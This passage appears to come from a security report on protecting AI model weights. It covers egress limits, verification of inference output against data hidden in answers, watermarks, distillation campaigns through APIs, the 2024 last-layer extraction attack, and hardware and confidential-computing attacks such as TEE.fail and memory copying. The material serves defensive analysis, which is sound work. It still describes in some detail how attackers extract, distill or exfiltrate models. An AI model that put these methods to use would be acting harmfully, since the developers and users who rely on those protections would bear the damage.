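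The case for output limits is therefore fairly strong for text and weak for richer media. Brown and colleagues estimate that a customer who receives ten pages of text a day needs 240,000 bits. One who also receives an image and half an hour each of audio and video needs about 9.2 billion, over 38,000 times as much. The developer could partly avoid this problem by producing media on separate machines from those that hold the language model's weights, so that only text has to leave the protected servers. That works less well if a single model produces both the text and the video.

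The compression experiments support the sceptics' doubts about how well limits protect weights, because they suggest that a limit based on the full file size could be many times too loose. They don't show that limits are useless, since a lower cap would still slow the theft of a compressed file. The experts probably disagreed partly because they had different businesses in mind. A laboratory that keeps its best model for its own researchers can accept limits that would ruin a public video service.

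### Checking answers and marking weights

A developer can also reduce how much of the permitted traffic a thief can use. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposes recomputing a model's answers on a separate, trusted server and checking for unexpected differences, since hiding data in an answer changes what the model would have written. Answers without hidden data also vary slightly, because the same calculation can give slightly different results on different hardware, and a thief can hide data only within that variation.

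The verification check was tested on four open models with 3 billion to 30 billion weights. On the largest, a thief trying to stay undetected could use less than 0.5% of the traffic's information capacity, which would slow the theft more than 200-fold. For a 1-terabyte model on a service that sends about a terabyte a day, the minimum time for a theft would rise from about one day to more than 200. If the thief could also compress the model 16-fold, 200 days would fall to about 12 or 13. That is still much longer than one day, but estimates of theft time should account for both verification and compression.

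It is unclear how many false alarms the check would raise, because the paper gives the false-positive rate as 10^-2 in one place and 10^-2 per cent in another. A million checks would produce 10,000 false alarms at the first rate and 100 at the second. A large provider might be able to investigate 100 but not 10,000. The check also flags faulty hardware and software bugs that alter answers.

Rinberg and colleagues distinguish between thefts that finish before anyone can respond, thefts that last days or weeks, and thefts so slow that the model may be out of date by the time they finish. They aim to make the thief choose between being caught and moving slowly. They present the check as a way to get from SL3 to SL4 and as a basis for SL5. It works only if the attacker doesn't control the trusted server, and it covers only data hidden in the model's answers, so a developer would still need to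 guard every other connection.

Brown and colleagues tried three defences that change the weights. One, training a model to resist compression, made it only 3% to 10% harder to compress, a small effect when compression can shrink the weights 16-fold. Another, regularly rearranging the weights so that pieces stolen at different times would not fit together, failed against an attacker who knew about the defence, at least for a single layer of a model. Recovering a whole model this way seemed much harder.

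They preferred the third defence, a forensic watermark, which is a hidden mark in the weights that records when and where a particular copy existed. It took a tenth of a second to compute on one GPU. They could still read the full mark without errors after further training on 1.2 million tokens. This was a mild test, since repairing the compressed Qwen model took a billion tokens, about 800 times as many. They did not test whether the mark would survive a deliberate attempt to remove it.

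A watermark helps the developer prove that a copy is stolen and find out where the leak occurred, but it doesn't prevent theft, and it is useful only once someone gets hold of the copy and examines its weights. A criminal group that sells or publishes a model might expose itself to this check. An intelligence agency that runs the model on its own computers would give the developer nothing to examine, so watermarks probably deter the most capable attackers least.

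### Thieves whom size does not hinder

Two terabytes fit on a portable drive, so someone who can reach the machines and carry storage out avoids the network cap. Brown and colleagues exclude such a person from their threat model. Redwood Research's post says that physical theft would remain possible, but that forcing thieves to attempt it would be a major gain. The data centre proposed in the post has a single entrance, where guards search everyone who leaves. The SL5 draft's rule that large transfers travel on physical media has the drawback of making it a legitimate part of someone's job to carry weights out of the building.

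A thief may also find a less secure copy that no cap protects. RAND's experts scored this route as open even to amateurs when a company has only basic defences. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic's August 2026 report says that the attack surface expands as the company adds computing capacity from providers whose security varies. A strict cap at the main data centre can therefore raise the attacker tier needed to steal the weights from there without changing the decisive tier for the whole system.

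Other attackers don't need to move the file. Someone who distils the model through its API never touches the weights, and the model's answers leave as ordinary traffic. An intruder who controls the servers can leave the weights in place and run the model there without monitoring. Greenblatt thought this would be considerably less harmful than losing the weights but could still cause huge problems. The developer can at least shut the intruder out once it detects the intrusion.

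## Copying a model through its query interface: experiments and observed campaigns

Anyone with an account can ask a model questions and keep the answers. There are two ways to copy a model using those answers. In model extraction, an attacker tries to work out some or all of the model's weights from them. Distillation uses them to train another model, which learns to do similar things but has its own weights.

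People often use "extraction" for both distillation and the recovery of a model's weights. *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (Google Threat Intelligence Group, 2026) defines a "model extraction attack" as gathering answers to train a new model, which is distillation. *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Zhao, 2025) covers distillation and weight recovery together. Only weight recovery, which is extraction in the narrow sense, puts the weights themselves at risk.

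### Why distillation needs no break-in

In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, the researcher Nathan Lambert traces the term "distillation" to a 2015 paper by Hinton, Vinyals and Dean. In the original technique, a "student" model learned to match a "teacher" model's probabilities for each possible output. People now use the word more loosely to mean that a developer collects a stronger model's answers, usually through an API, and trains its own model to predict them. The stronger model can also grade the weaker one's work or write exercises for it. AI companies routinely distill their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions.

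Google's analysts observed that thieves used to break into companies to steal trade secrets, but for many AI services "this approach is no longer required". Someone who distills a model through its query interface may be breaking a contract instead. Google's terms of service forbid distilling its Gemini models without permission, and Anthropic does not sell access to its Claude models in China.

The older attacker tiers concern weaknesses in a system, so they do not cover a customer that only buys a model's answers. On the Defense Science Board's scale, such a company would not reach even Tier I, however rich it was.

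People still tend to describe distillation as a break-in. In April 2026, Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, published a memo about distillation. The Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) described foreign entities "cracking into" American networks. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, quotes a passage from the memo that refers to campaigns to "distill US frontier AI systems", which is a different activity from breaking into networks.

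### The 2024 extraction experiment

Before 2024, researchers had recovered complete neural networks from their outputs, but only small, simple ones. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, were the first to recover precise weights from commercial language models. They recovered only the last layer, which turns the model's internal state into a score for every token in its vocabulary.

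For under $20 in queries, they obtained this layer from OpenAI's ada and babbage models, which OpenAI has since retired. They also learned each model's width, the number of values in its internal state, which was 1,024 for ada and 2,048 for babbage. OpenAI had never confirmed either figure. For the more capable gpt-3.5-turbo, they found the width for under $200 and estimated that the layer would cost less than $2,000, but they did not take it, to keep the weights secure. OpenAI approved the work in advance, checked the results and asked the team to keep gpt-3.5-turbo's width secret.

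The last layer is a small part of a large model. If a model has N weights, a width of h and a vocabulary of l tokens, the layer's share of the weights is

l × h / N.

Carlini and colleagues also tested their method on LLaMA, a family of open models with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. The version with 7 billion weights has a width of 4,096, so its last layer holds about 131 million weights, or 1.9% of the total. The version with 65 billion weights has a width of 8,192, and its last layer holds 0.4% of the total.

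The researchers recovered even this layer only in scrambled form, multiplied by an unknown table of numbers, and they proved that no one can recover the exact original from this kind of model's answers alone. They saw no immediate practical use for the layer and no obvious way to reach a second one. The width is of some interest to a competitor because it often rises with a model's total size, which many developers keep secret.

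An amateur (OC1) could afford the $20, yet RAND's experts thought extraction feasible only for OC4 and above. Both can be true because recovering one scrambled layer brings an attacker hardly any closer to a working copy of the model. The work also took 14 researchers with unusual expertise, although another group independently found the same weakness at about the same time.

OpenAI and Google changed their APIs in response. The attack had relied on two optional settings that looked harmless. Removing one would stop the attack, but some customers used it to control the form of the model's answers. Allowing each setting but forbidding customers to combine them would make the attack about ten times more expensive. Extracting gpt-3.5-turbo's last layer would then cost as much as $20,000, beyond an OC2 budget, but ada's would still cost an amateur no more than about $200. Adding random noise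 to the model's scores would also work, but could make the model less useful.

Much of the research since then has concerned imitation. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of six "extraction" attacks on models that return only text. The attackers use the text to train substitutes and do not recover weights. *Let Them Steal* (2026), a paper about a defence, cites the 2024 experiment in its history of the field for partially extracting commercial language models. No published experiment appears to have recovered more than that one layer.

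### The campaigns that developers and agencies reported

Three American developers complained of distillation in February 2026. In a memo to a US House committee, OpenAI accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American models (Taipei Times, 2026). Google described a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts, apparently meant to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. It attributed such attempts to private companies and researchers around the world, and said that in 2025 it had seen no direct attacks on frontier models by the state-linked hacking groups it tracks.

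Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gave the most detail. The company counted more than 16 million exchanges that three Chinese developers had with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In June it accused a fourth developer, Alibaba, in a letter to a Senate committee. According to ChinaTechNews' *Alibaba Faces Allegations of Stealing AI Capabilities from Anthropic* (2026), the letter described about 28.8 million exchanges through roughly 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June.

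On 8 September, the NSA, CISA and FBI named six companies in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies allege a total of billions of tokens over millions of exchanges since at least late 2024. The table compares their allegations with Anthropic's counts.

| Company and its models | Alleged sources and period | Exchanges Anthropic counted |
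|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek (V3, R1) | Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, late 2024 to mid-2025 | Over 150,000 |
| Moonshot AI (Kimi) | Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, since at least mid-2025 | Over 3.4 million |
| MiniMax (M2) | Claude and Gemini, late 2025 | Over 13 million |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | Claude and GPT-5, late 2025 | About 28.8 million, in spring 2026 |
| StepFun (Step 4) | Claude and GPT-5 versions, late 2025 to early 2026 | – |
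| Z.AI (GLM) | GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus, by mid-2026 | – |

The companies allegedly sought mostly commercially valuable skills. Anthropic said DeepSeek concentrated on reasoning, Moonshot on tool use, coding and computer vision, and MiniMax on coding and coordinating tools. The agencies' list for DeepSeek also includes legal tasks and creative writing.

### How far the evidence goes

Anthropic said it was highly confident in its attributions. It said it had traced the DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers, matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff, and compared the timing of MiniMax's queries with the company's public product plans. Other companies had seen some of the same activity. The claims are specific and Anthropic can read its own logs, but outsiders can't check the claims because the logs are private. Anthropic also competes with the companies it accused, and it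 used the same post to argue for restricting their access to chips.

The agencies published little underlying data, and their list for DeepSeek contains an error or is at least confused. They wrote that DeepSeek drew on 12 American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. DeepSeek first released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, before most of those 12 models existed. It updated V3 in March 2025 and R1 in May, which explains part of the discrepancy. But the list also includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released at the end of September. DeepSeek released V3.1 in August and V3.2 later in the year, so the agencies may have meant those versions and given the wrong period. This is a reason to treat their other dates with care, though it doesn't clear DeepSeek.

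The agencies' list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI had published, so copying its answers took nothing that OpenAI was keeping private. MiniMax allegedly used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, for its own software work as well as to collect training data. If Anthropic's count includes the software work, it overstates how much MiniMax collected for training.

A spokesperson for China's Ministry of Commerce defended the companies, calling the accusations groundless and without legal basis and describing distillation as a neutral technique that American firms use too, according to CTILS's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms*. The ministry had already answered accusations about Moonshot's Kimi K3 model. *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University,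 points out that the earlier statement flatly denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models while arguing that the practice was widespread in both countries.

The ministry has a point about American companies. Thinking Machines, a US developer, used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its Inkling model, according to Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable level territory* (2026). But Kimi K2.5 is an open model, and the American complaint is about copying without permission.

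The campaigns very probably happened. Three competing developers reported similar activity in the same month, and Anthropic's claims are detailed enough that the accused companies could contest them. The evidence on how much the copying helped is much weaker.

### How much distillation contributed

The agencies called distillation the "critical core" of the six companies' development of AI, but they inferred this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, which is not strong evidence. If an average exchange produced 1,000 tokens, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges with Claude would total 150 million tokens, about a hundred-thousandth of the 14.8 trillion on which DeepSeek reported training V3. DeepSeek may have collected far more from other developers, or from Anthropic without being noticed. A small amount of data can also matter a great deal late in training, when a developer is teaching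 a model to reason or use tools. Token counts therefore can't show whether distillation was as important as the agencies claimed.

Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, argues that people have oversold the effect of distillation. Beren thinks answers from frontier models are a very efficient way to get a model started on reasoning, but that they are far from the main driver of Chinese progress and that losing them would not massively hamper the companies. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* likewise predicts a temporary setback, worst for independent developers and milder for big technology companies with their own data. Yet the largest campaign Anthropic has reported was by Alibaba, one of the biggest of those companies. Alibaba may have distilled Claude because it was convenient, or the big companies may depend on American models more than Interconnected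 suggests.

It is also getting harder to tell which models a developer has distilled from. Lambert expects developers to rely more on open models as teachers, and says in *How distillation is used today* that these may be easier to distil from because anyone can modify them. A Chinese company could then stop distilling from Claude and GPT and use open models instead, so continued improvement in its models would not show that the earlier copying had been unimportant.

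No public experiment compares one of these models with a version trained without answers from American models. Distillation probably helped the companies catch up in the skills they targeted, but by an unknown amount.

### A distilled copy compared with stolen weights

An attacker who steals the weights immediately has the same model as the developer, while one who uses distillation has to build a new model, and the result depends on the attacker's own engineers as well as on the teacher model.

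The accused companies' models give a rough idea of how close such a copy can come. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, found that Z.AI's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, and about as capable in cyber skills as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. The agencies' allegation might suggest that Z.AI had already trained GLM-5.2 on answers from GPT-5.5. If so, it only matched an older OpenAI model overall. Z.AI may instead have saved those answers for a later model.

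Kimi K3 came closer, performing within three points of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at a much lower cost per task, according to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*. The agencies say that Moonshot trained it on a significant amount of Fable 5 data. But the article attributes K3's efficiency to new features of its architecture, which Moonshot could not have learned from Claude's answers. Moonshot acknowledged a "noticeable gap in user experience" compared with Fable 5 and GPT 5.6 Sol, as quoted in MarketWatch's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley*.

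Kratsios took a similar view of distilled models in general. According to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), the memo describes models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost. The Washington Examiner adds that they do not reproduce the American models' full capabilities. Distilled models can still match the originals on particular tests, and *Let Them Steal* mentions a 2022 study in which a student model beat its teacher on some benchmarks.

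The answers are fairly cheap to buy. Fortune gives Fable's price as $50 per million output tokens. If Alibaba's 28.8 million exchanges averaged 1,000 output tokens each, the answers would cost about $1.4 million at that price, excluding the smaller charge for the questions. The total would rise with longer answers and fall with a cheaper model. A thief who steals the weights avoids the greater expense of training a capable student model, which takes chips, engineers and a good model to start from.

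These prices bear on a dispute over DeepSeek's reported training cost of $5.6 million, which astonished investors. The agencies called the figure misleading because it left out the true cost of the distilled data. At $50 per million tokens, even 10 billion tokens would have added only $500,000, or 9%. The agencies' objection makes more sense if they meant what American companies had spent developing the abilities that DeepSeek copied, an expense DeepSeek would have avoided.

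Distillation is also slower. Alibaba's alleged campaign lasted 45 days, and training on the answers takes further time. But unlike a thief with one stolen file, a distiller can keep up with a developer's new releases. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its queries to it within 24 hours. A developer that catches a distiller can also cut off further answers, whereas a thief who has the whole file needs nothing more from the developer.

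Anthropic expects that illicitly distilled models will mostly lack the original's safeguards, such as its refusal to help with biological weapons. A distilled model can in principle learn these safeguards too. *Let Them Steal* cites a 2024 study in which the copy kept both the original's abilities and its safety properties. The distiller decides whether to keep the safeguards, much as someone who steals a model's weights can decide whether to train them out.

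Egress limits would not stop a campaign on Alibaba's alleged scale, because 28.8 billion tokens take up only about 61 gigabytes.

### Defences and their cost to honest customers

Developers have described many defences against distillation but published few measurements of how well they work. Part of the difficulty, according to Liu and colleagues, is that earlier studies tested defences on different models, with different numbers of queries and different aims, so nobody could compare the results. Their benchmark tests ten defences under the same conditions, including two attacks designed to get around them.

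**Detection.** A single question from a distiller usually looks innocent. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) therefore treats the problem as one of monitoring traffic, because a signal that is weak in one query can build up over many. Suppose that each query is r times as likely to come from a distiller as from an ordinary customer, and that the queries are independent. After n queries, the evidence favours a distiller by a factor of

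r^n.

Alibaba's alleged campaign averaged about 1,150 exchanges per account. If r is 1.01, the evidence from that many exchanges favours a distiller by a factor of about 95,000. If r is only 1.001, the factor is about 3, which is useless when nearly all customers are honest. If the developer could link ten such accounts, their combined evidence would raise the factor to about 100,000. These figures are too optimistic because real queries are not independent, but they show why Anthropic has built tools to detect coordinated accounts.

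Detection has had some success. Google said it recognised the 100,000-prompt campaign against Gemini in real time and protected the model's internal reasoning, and Anthropic caught MiniMax before MiniMax released the model it was training. Stopping a detected campaign is harder. When Anthropic banned accounts, others replaced them within hours, according to Just Security, a legal and policy website. Carlini and colleagues also warned that earlier systems for detecting malicious queries were often easy to defeat.

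A per-account limit low enough to hinder a campaign of this kind would inconvenience many ordinary customers. Spread over 45 days, 1,150 exchanges come to about 26 a day, which someone who uses a chatbot at work could easily send. Providers could instead count queries across accounts, but Carlini and colleagues pointed out, when discussing limits against extraction, that pooling everyone's queries creates serious privacy risks. Stricter identity checks avoid that problem but make things harder for new customers. Anthropic has tightened these checks for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes that distillers had used most.

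**Altered answers.** The agencies recommend subtly changing the answers given to suspected distillers to make those answers less useful as training data. Google says it has defences that can "degrade student model performance", but doesn't say by how much. Anthropic was still developing its own in February 2026 and wanted them not to affect legitimate customers. That will be difficult if detection is imperfect. If a developer wrongly suspected 0.1% of a million honest customers, a thousand customers would receive worse answers, and they might not notice because the changes are meant to be subtle.

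Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and that text is especially valuable for training a student model. Google normally shows customers only a summary of Gemini's reasoning. Distillers seem to think the full version is worth having, since one campaign sent Gemini 100,000 prompts to get it and Moonshot later tried to reconstruct Claude's. Showing only a summary also makes it harder for honest customers to check how the model reached its answer.

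**Shared intelligence.** A campaign spread across several developers may look small to each one. Anthropic passes technical indicators to other AI companies, cloud providers and the authorities, and the agencies want the industry to compare activity across all services that sell access. Nobody has published figures on how many campaigns this has stopped. Lawfare's writers doubted that the US government's plan would frighten Chinese developers.

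### Which tier a distilling company belongs to

A company like Moonshot is hard to place in RAND's tiers. It raised $2 billion in May 2026, according to Fortune, which is twice the budget of an OC5 operation, and it employs some of the world's better AI engineers. But the alleged campaign required none of the hacking that distinguishes OC4 from OC2, and an amateur could have sent any one of the queries.

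The evidence does not justify counting the distillers as state attackers merely because they are large and Chinese. The agencies wrote that the six companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness", which falls short of the state support behind an OC4 attack. Google's account of private companies and researchers in many countries also supports this conclusion.

RAND's experts put the threshold for distillation at OC3, which still seems reasonable for a narrow copy. Google gives the example of a business that copies a competitor's model for analysing financial data. A small team could probably do this within OC3's budget of $1 million. A broad copy of a frontier model requires the ability to build a near-frontier model, which the tiers do not measure. A state hacking group with 100 specialists and $10 million may be able to enter networks that Moonshot cannot, but it would have to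 give the model's answers to a company like Moonshot to get much use from them. RAND's simplifying assumption that each tier can do everything the tiers below it can therefore does not hold for broad copying.

The most useful attacker category for the broad copy is probably a rival AI developer, considered separately from OC1 to OC5. Moving from SL3 to SL5 does little to stop such a rival if the model's developer keeps selling the same answers to the same customers. Who can buy access and how much the answers reveal matter more, and a model that its developer uses only internally is not exposed at all. However, cutting off the answers could give a company that had come to rely on them more reason to want the weights. To get those, it would need an insider or a break-in, which the ordinary tiers do cover.

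## Shared cloud and accelerator hardware: laboratory demonstrations

A developer can encrypt its weights on disk and in transit, but an accelerator can only compute with decrypted weights. To run a model, the developer loads the weights into the accelerator's memory, and the chip reads them again for every token it produces. Jain, Go and Mahajan (2026) point out in *CloakLM*, a paper on protecting that memory, that the weights stay there unchanged for as long as the service runs. An attacker who captures only part of them can therefore come back for the rest. During training, by contrast, the weights change constantly, so a partial copy soon goes out of date.

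### Who else can reach the hardware

Jain and colleagues name OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral among the developers that run models on hardware they do not physically control. The cloud operator owns the servers and the connections between them, and its technicians can open the machines. Other customers may share the network, the rack and sometimes the machine. Chip makers also supply drivers and firmware (software built into the hardware), which have extensive access to the chip's activity. At SL4, RAND calls for source code audits of all such hardware, and it describes GPUs and network cards as "a particularly large gap".

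How much a developer shares with other cloud customers depends on what it rents. Jain and colleagues say that large language models usually occupy whole machines because they are too big to share one. A frontier developer therefore probably has its GPUs to itself but shares the building and the network that links the GPUs.

### Leaks between customers of one machine

Researchers disclosed LeftoverLocals in January 2024. The flaw let one program read another program's data on GPUs from Apple, Qualcomm, AMD and Imagination. In *LeftoverLocals*, Sorensen and Khlaaf (2024) used it to listen in on another user's conversation with a language model, which required running a program on the same GPU. Their employer, Trail of Bits, reported in its announcement, *LeftoverLocals* (2024), that one AMD card leaked about 5.5 megabytes each time it was put to work.

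The demonstration exposed a model's answers, and RAND noted that the leaked memory might also include weights. However, 5.5 megabytes is only about 0.04% of a model with 7 billion 16-bit weights. According to BeyondMachines' *LeftoverLocals vulnerability leak LLM responses to other users on same GPUs*, Imagination released a fix while AMD and Qualcomm were still working on theirs, and Nvidia, Intel and Arm reported that their GPUs were unaffected. Jain and colleagues put Nvidia's share of the accelerator market at about 92%, so the flaw probably did not affect most of the hardware that runs frontier models.

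A flaw in Nvidia's Container Toolkit, disclosed in July 2025, did affect the company's customers. Cloud services often run each customer's software in a separate container, which should have access only to its own files and programs. The toolkit lets containers use GPUs. Wiz, the security company that found the flaw, reported in *NVIDIAScape* that a malicious container could take full control of the host machine. An ordinary customer of a vulnerable service could have supplied that container, and SC Media's *3-line exploit revealed for critical NVIDIA Container Toolkit flaw* lists proprietary AI models among the data at risk. The flaw scored 9.0 out of 10 for severity. Nvidia fixed it in version 1.17.8 of the toolkit, according to Positive Technologies' *PT-2025-29902* (2025).

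Wiz demonstrated control of a machine, but not the further step of taking a model from it. The official record of the flaw, MITRE's *CVE-2025-23266* (2025), includes an assessment by the US cybersecurity agency CISA that lists no known exploitation. The assessment dates from 18 July 2025, the same month the flaw was disclosed, so it does not cover later attacks on services that were slow to update.

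Renting whole machines is the simplest defence against both flaws, because no other customer's programs then run beside the model. RAND asks for more at SL4, where it considers a cloud service insufficient unless the developer's hardware has at least its own room. It suspects that standard cloud services cannot provide the isolation it wants, though a "more boutique service" might.

### Copying the accelerator's memory

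Two earlier laboratory attacks, Hermes and TunnelS, recovered models, and Jain and colleagues reproduced both to test a defence. In Hermes, researchers reconstructed an exact copy of a neural network from the traffic between a server's main processor and its GPU. Observing that traffic requires physical access. To reproduce Hermes, Jain and colleagues simulated the observing device instead of building one, and recovered a small classifier.

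TunnelS copies a GPU's memory through a machine that isn't running the model. The CloakLM paper describes the required access in two ways, as control of the drivers on another machine and as physical access to the accelerator. Which description is right matters a great deal, because another cloud customer might gain the first kind of access but not the second.

The team rebuilt models of up to 11 gigabytes from such memory copies in about eight hours. This is the closest of the demonstrations here to the theft of a language model's weights. The test favoured the attacker, who already knew the model's architecture and had a correct answer to check the result against. The team tested nothing near the size of a 2-terabyte model, which would be about 180 times as large as an 11-gigabyte one and spread over many GPUs.

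Without the defence, copying 48 gigabytes took about 45 seconds. At that speed, the size of a frontier model is much less of an obstacle than on a monitored network connection. An egress limit helps only if it covers every route out of the hardware, and in a rented data centre the operator controls many of those routes.

Two other recent attacks on accelerators alter data without copying it, so neither is evidence about theft. Lyngaas (2026), in *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows*, reported on one that made chatbots give faulty answers. Amir (2026), in *Another Rowhammer attack has been detected*, described another, on Nvidia's workstation GPUs, that casts doubt on the error correction Nvidia had recommended as protection.

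### Side channels and the key

RAND warned that a side channel could leak the key that decrypts a model's weights, although many experts doubt that one could leak the whole model. A typical strong encryption key is 256 bits long, while 2 terabytes of weights is 16 trillion bits. At one bit per second, leaking the key would take about four minutes, and leaking the weights would take about 500,000 years.

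An attacker who has the key still needs the encrypted file, which is as large as the weights themselves, so its size still slows the theft. But developers may guard encrypted copies, such as backups, less closely because nobody can read them without the key. Anyone with a leaked key could decrypt those copies, so it makes sense to monitor and limit the movement of encrypted weights as strictly as that of unencrypted ones.

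RAND cites an experiment in which researchers extracted decryption keys from outside a room, using equipment that cost $3,000. An OC2 attacker could afford that, but RAND's experts thought side-channel attacks were feasible only from OC4 upwards. The attacker also needs expertise and physical access to a spot near the target. Jain and colleagues say that attacks on accelerators based on timing traffic over shared connections reveal only coarse properties of a model, such as its size or architecture. RAND thought accelerators were more vulnerable than older kinds of chip because they are newer, and expected more specialised attacks to follow. At SL5, it recommends adding noise and delays to hide the signals.

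### What confidential computing protects

Confidential computing, which RAND's experts strongly favoured, addresses the problem of trusting the cloud operator. The processor runs the developer's software in an isolated virtual machine and encrypts that machine's memory with keys that the operator's software never has. The hardware also performs attestation by signing a record of the software it has loaded, which the developer can check before sending the key that unlocks the weights. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how Nvidia extends this protection to its accelerators, which release their own session keys only after attestation succeeds.

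The GPU version has become easier to obtain since RAND's report. By September 2025, Microsoft's and Google's clouds offered Nvidia's H100 accelerators in confidential mode, according to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025). The same paper found that the H100 does not encrypt its own memory and leaves the direct connections between accelerators unprotected.

Sources disagree about whether Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, closed the first gap. *Confidential LLM Inference* credits Blackwell's B100 with memory encryption. Jain and colleagues write that Blackwell controls who may read the memory but leaves its contents as plain text, because encryption would slow every calculation too much. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* calls the weights "protected" in GPU memory, which fits either account. The difference matters mainly if an attacker can read the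 memory chips directly rather than working through software. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security study of Nvidia's system, says that Nvidia did not design it to resist sophisticated physical attacks of this kind.

Confidential computing also has limited coverage and adds delay. Jain and colleagues say that the largest protected unit is a single rack, so traffic between racks travels without this encryption, and that one machine lacking the feature breaks the guarantee for a whole cluster. They put the added delay at about 10% to 20% and say that most models run without confidential computing.

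### Attacks on confidential computing

In October 2025, researchers disclosed TEE.fail, an attack on the confidential computing features of Intel's and AMD's latest server processors. The attack requires a small device inside the server. It also requires control of the server's operating system (Schneier, 2025, *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*). Battering RAM and WireTap, two similar attacks published shortly before, worked only on machines with an older type of memory. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026, *TEE.fail*) spent less than $1,000 on their set-up, mostly on second-hand equipment. Earlier work had put the cost of such a set-up at around $170,000.

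Researchers obtained the keys that Intel machines use to prove they are genuine. With these keys, they passed Nvidia's attestation checks while running AI software without any protection. A developer relying on those checks could have sent the decryption key for its weights to an unprotected machine.

*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) describes an attack using parts costing $159, excluding research and labour. The attacker needs control of the server's own software and one brief visit to install a device, and can do the rest remotely. On Intel processors, the researchers could read the memory of another customer's protected virtual machine and forge attestation evidence. AMD's equivalent protection is also affected.

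Neither team took a model's weights, but their results still matter for weight security. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* explains that the virtual machine on the main processor holds all the sensitive data before passing it to the accelerator. If that machine isn't secure, the data can be exposed before the accelerator's own protections apply.

TEE.fail has no quick fix. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that it could not fix the memory encryption of existing processors with an update, and *TEE Anchor* (2026) says that removing the underlying weakness requires new hardware. Intel and AMD consider such physical attacks out of scope, and AMD planned no firmware updates, according to the forum post *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*.

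Customers can instead check where a machine is, which ordinary attestation does not reveal. Flashbots, a blockchain research organisation, observes that a valid attestation looks the same whether the server is in a major data centre or a garage. Some services now verify a machine's location or accept only particular processors known to be in secure buildings. That should help a developer renting from a large cloud company, since *TEE Anchor* notes that closely guarded data centres resist these attacks better. But the developer then depends on the operator's guards and technicians again, and the appeal of confidential computing was that developers would not have to trust the operator. Checking location also does not meet RAND's SL4 benchmark, which requires confidential computing itself to resist physical attack.

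Some weaknesses can be exploited without physical access to the hardware. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports using only software to extract a root secret from Milan, an older generation of AMD's server processors. According to SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026), a team led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden found that an attacker could silently divert a customer's connection to a compromised machine, even when the customer uses the protocol for checking a confidential server before connecting. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the evidence from that check to the connection, and none prevented the diversion.

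### Scrambling the weights and controlling the key

CloakLM, the defence that Jain and colleagues tested, leaves the weights readable but scatters them in memory. AI software normally stores a model in long, orderly stretches of memory, which makes a raw copy fairly easy to interpret. CloakLM shuffles the order of the layers, spreads each one around the memory, and fills the connection to the main processor with harmless traffic to slow any copying. The model still runs correctly because the legitimate software can locate every piece.

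With CloakLM in place, Jain and colleagues could not rebuild even a 64-megabyte model in eight hours, which had been enough time to rebuild 11 gigabytes without it. Copying 48 gigabytes took more than eight minutes instead of 45 seconds. In the simulated Hermes attack, the accuracy of the stolen classifier fell from about 90% to about 50%, no better than guessing between its two possible answers.

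The defence added no measurable delay to the models' answers. Shuffling took about 1.5 seconds per GPU, and loading took 9.1 seconds longer for a model with 8 billion weights and 35.5 seconds longer for one with 30 billion. The paper summarises the loading delay as 1.1 seconds per gigabyte, but its figures fit 1.1 seconds per billion weights better, and a billion weights often take up two gigabytes. These delays are small for a service that loads a model once and runs it for weeks. The team tested models of 8 to 30 billion weights on one or two GPUs, so the overhead for a frontier model is uncertain.

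CloakLM assumes that the server running the model, including the software that manages its virtual machines, is trustworthy. It would not have helped against the container flaw, which gave the attacker control of the server, and it offers little protection from an operator who controls the management software. Jain and colleagues present it as a way to make theft harder and as a complement to confidential computing. Attackers who know about the shuffling may find better ways to undo it than the team tried.

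The Weight Custody Manifest protects the key that decrypts a model's weights. OPAQUE, a confidential computing company, released this open standard in September 2026 for developers whose customers want to run a model on their own infrastructure. The weights stay encrypted until the customer's hardware proves it meets conditions the developer approved. The developer can withdraw access if those conditions change, but cannot recall a readable copy that someone has already made.

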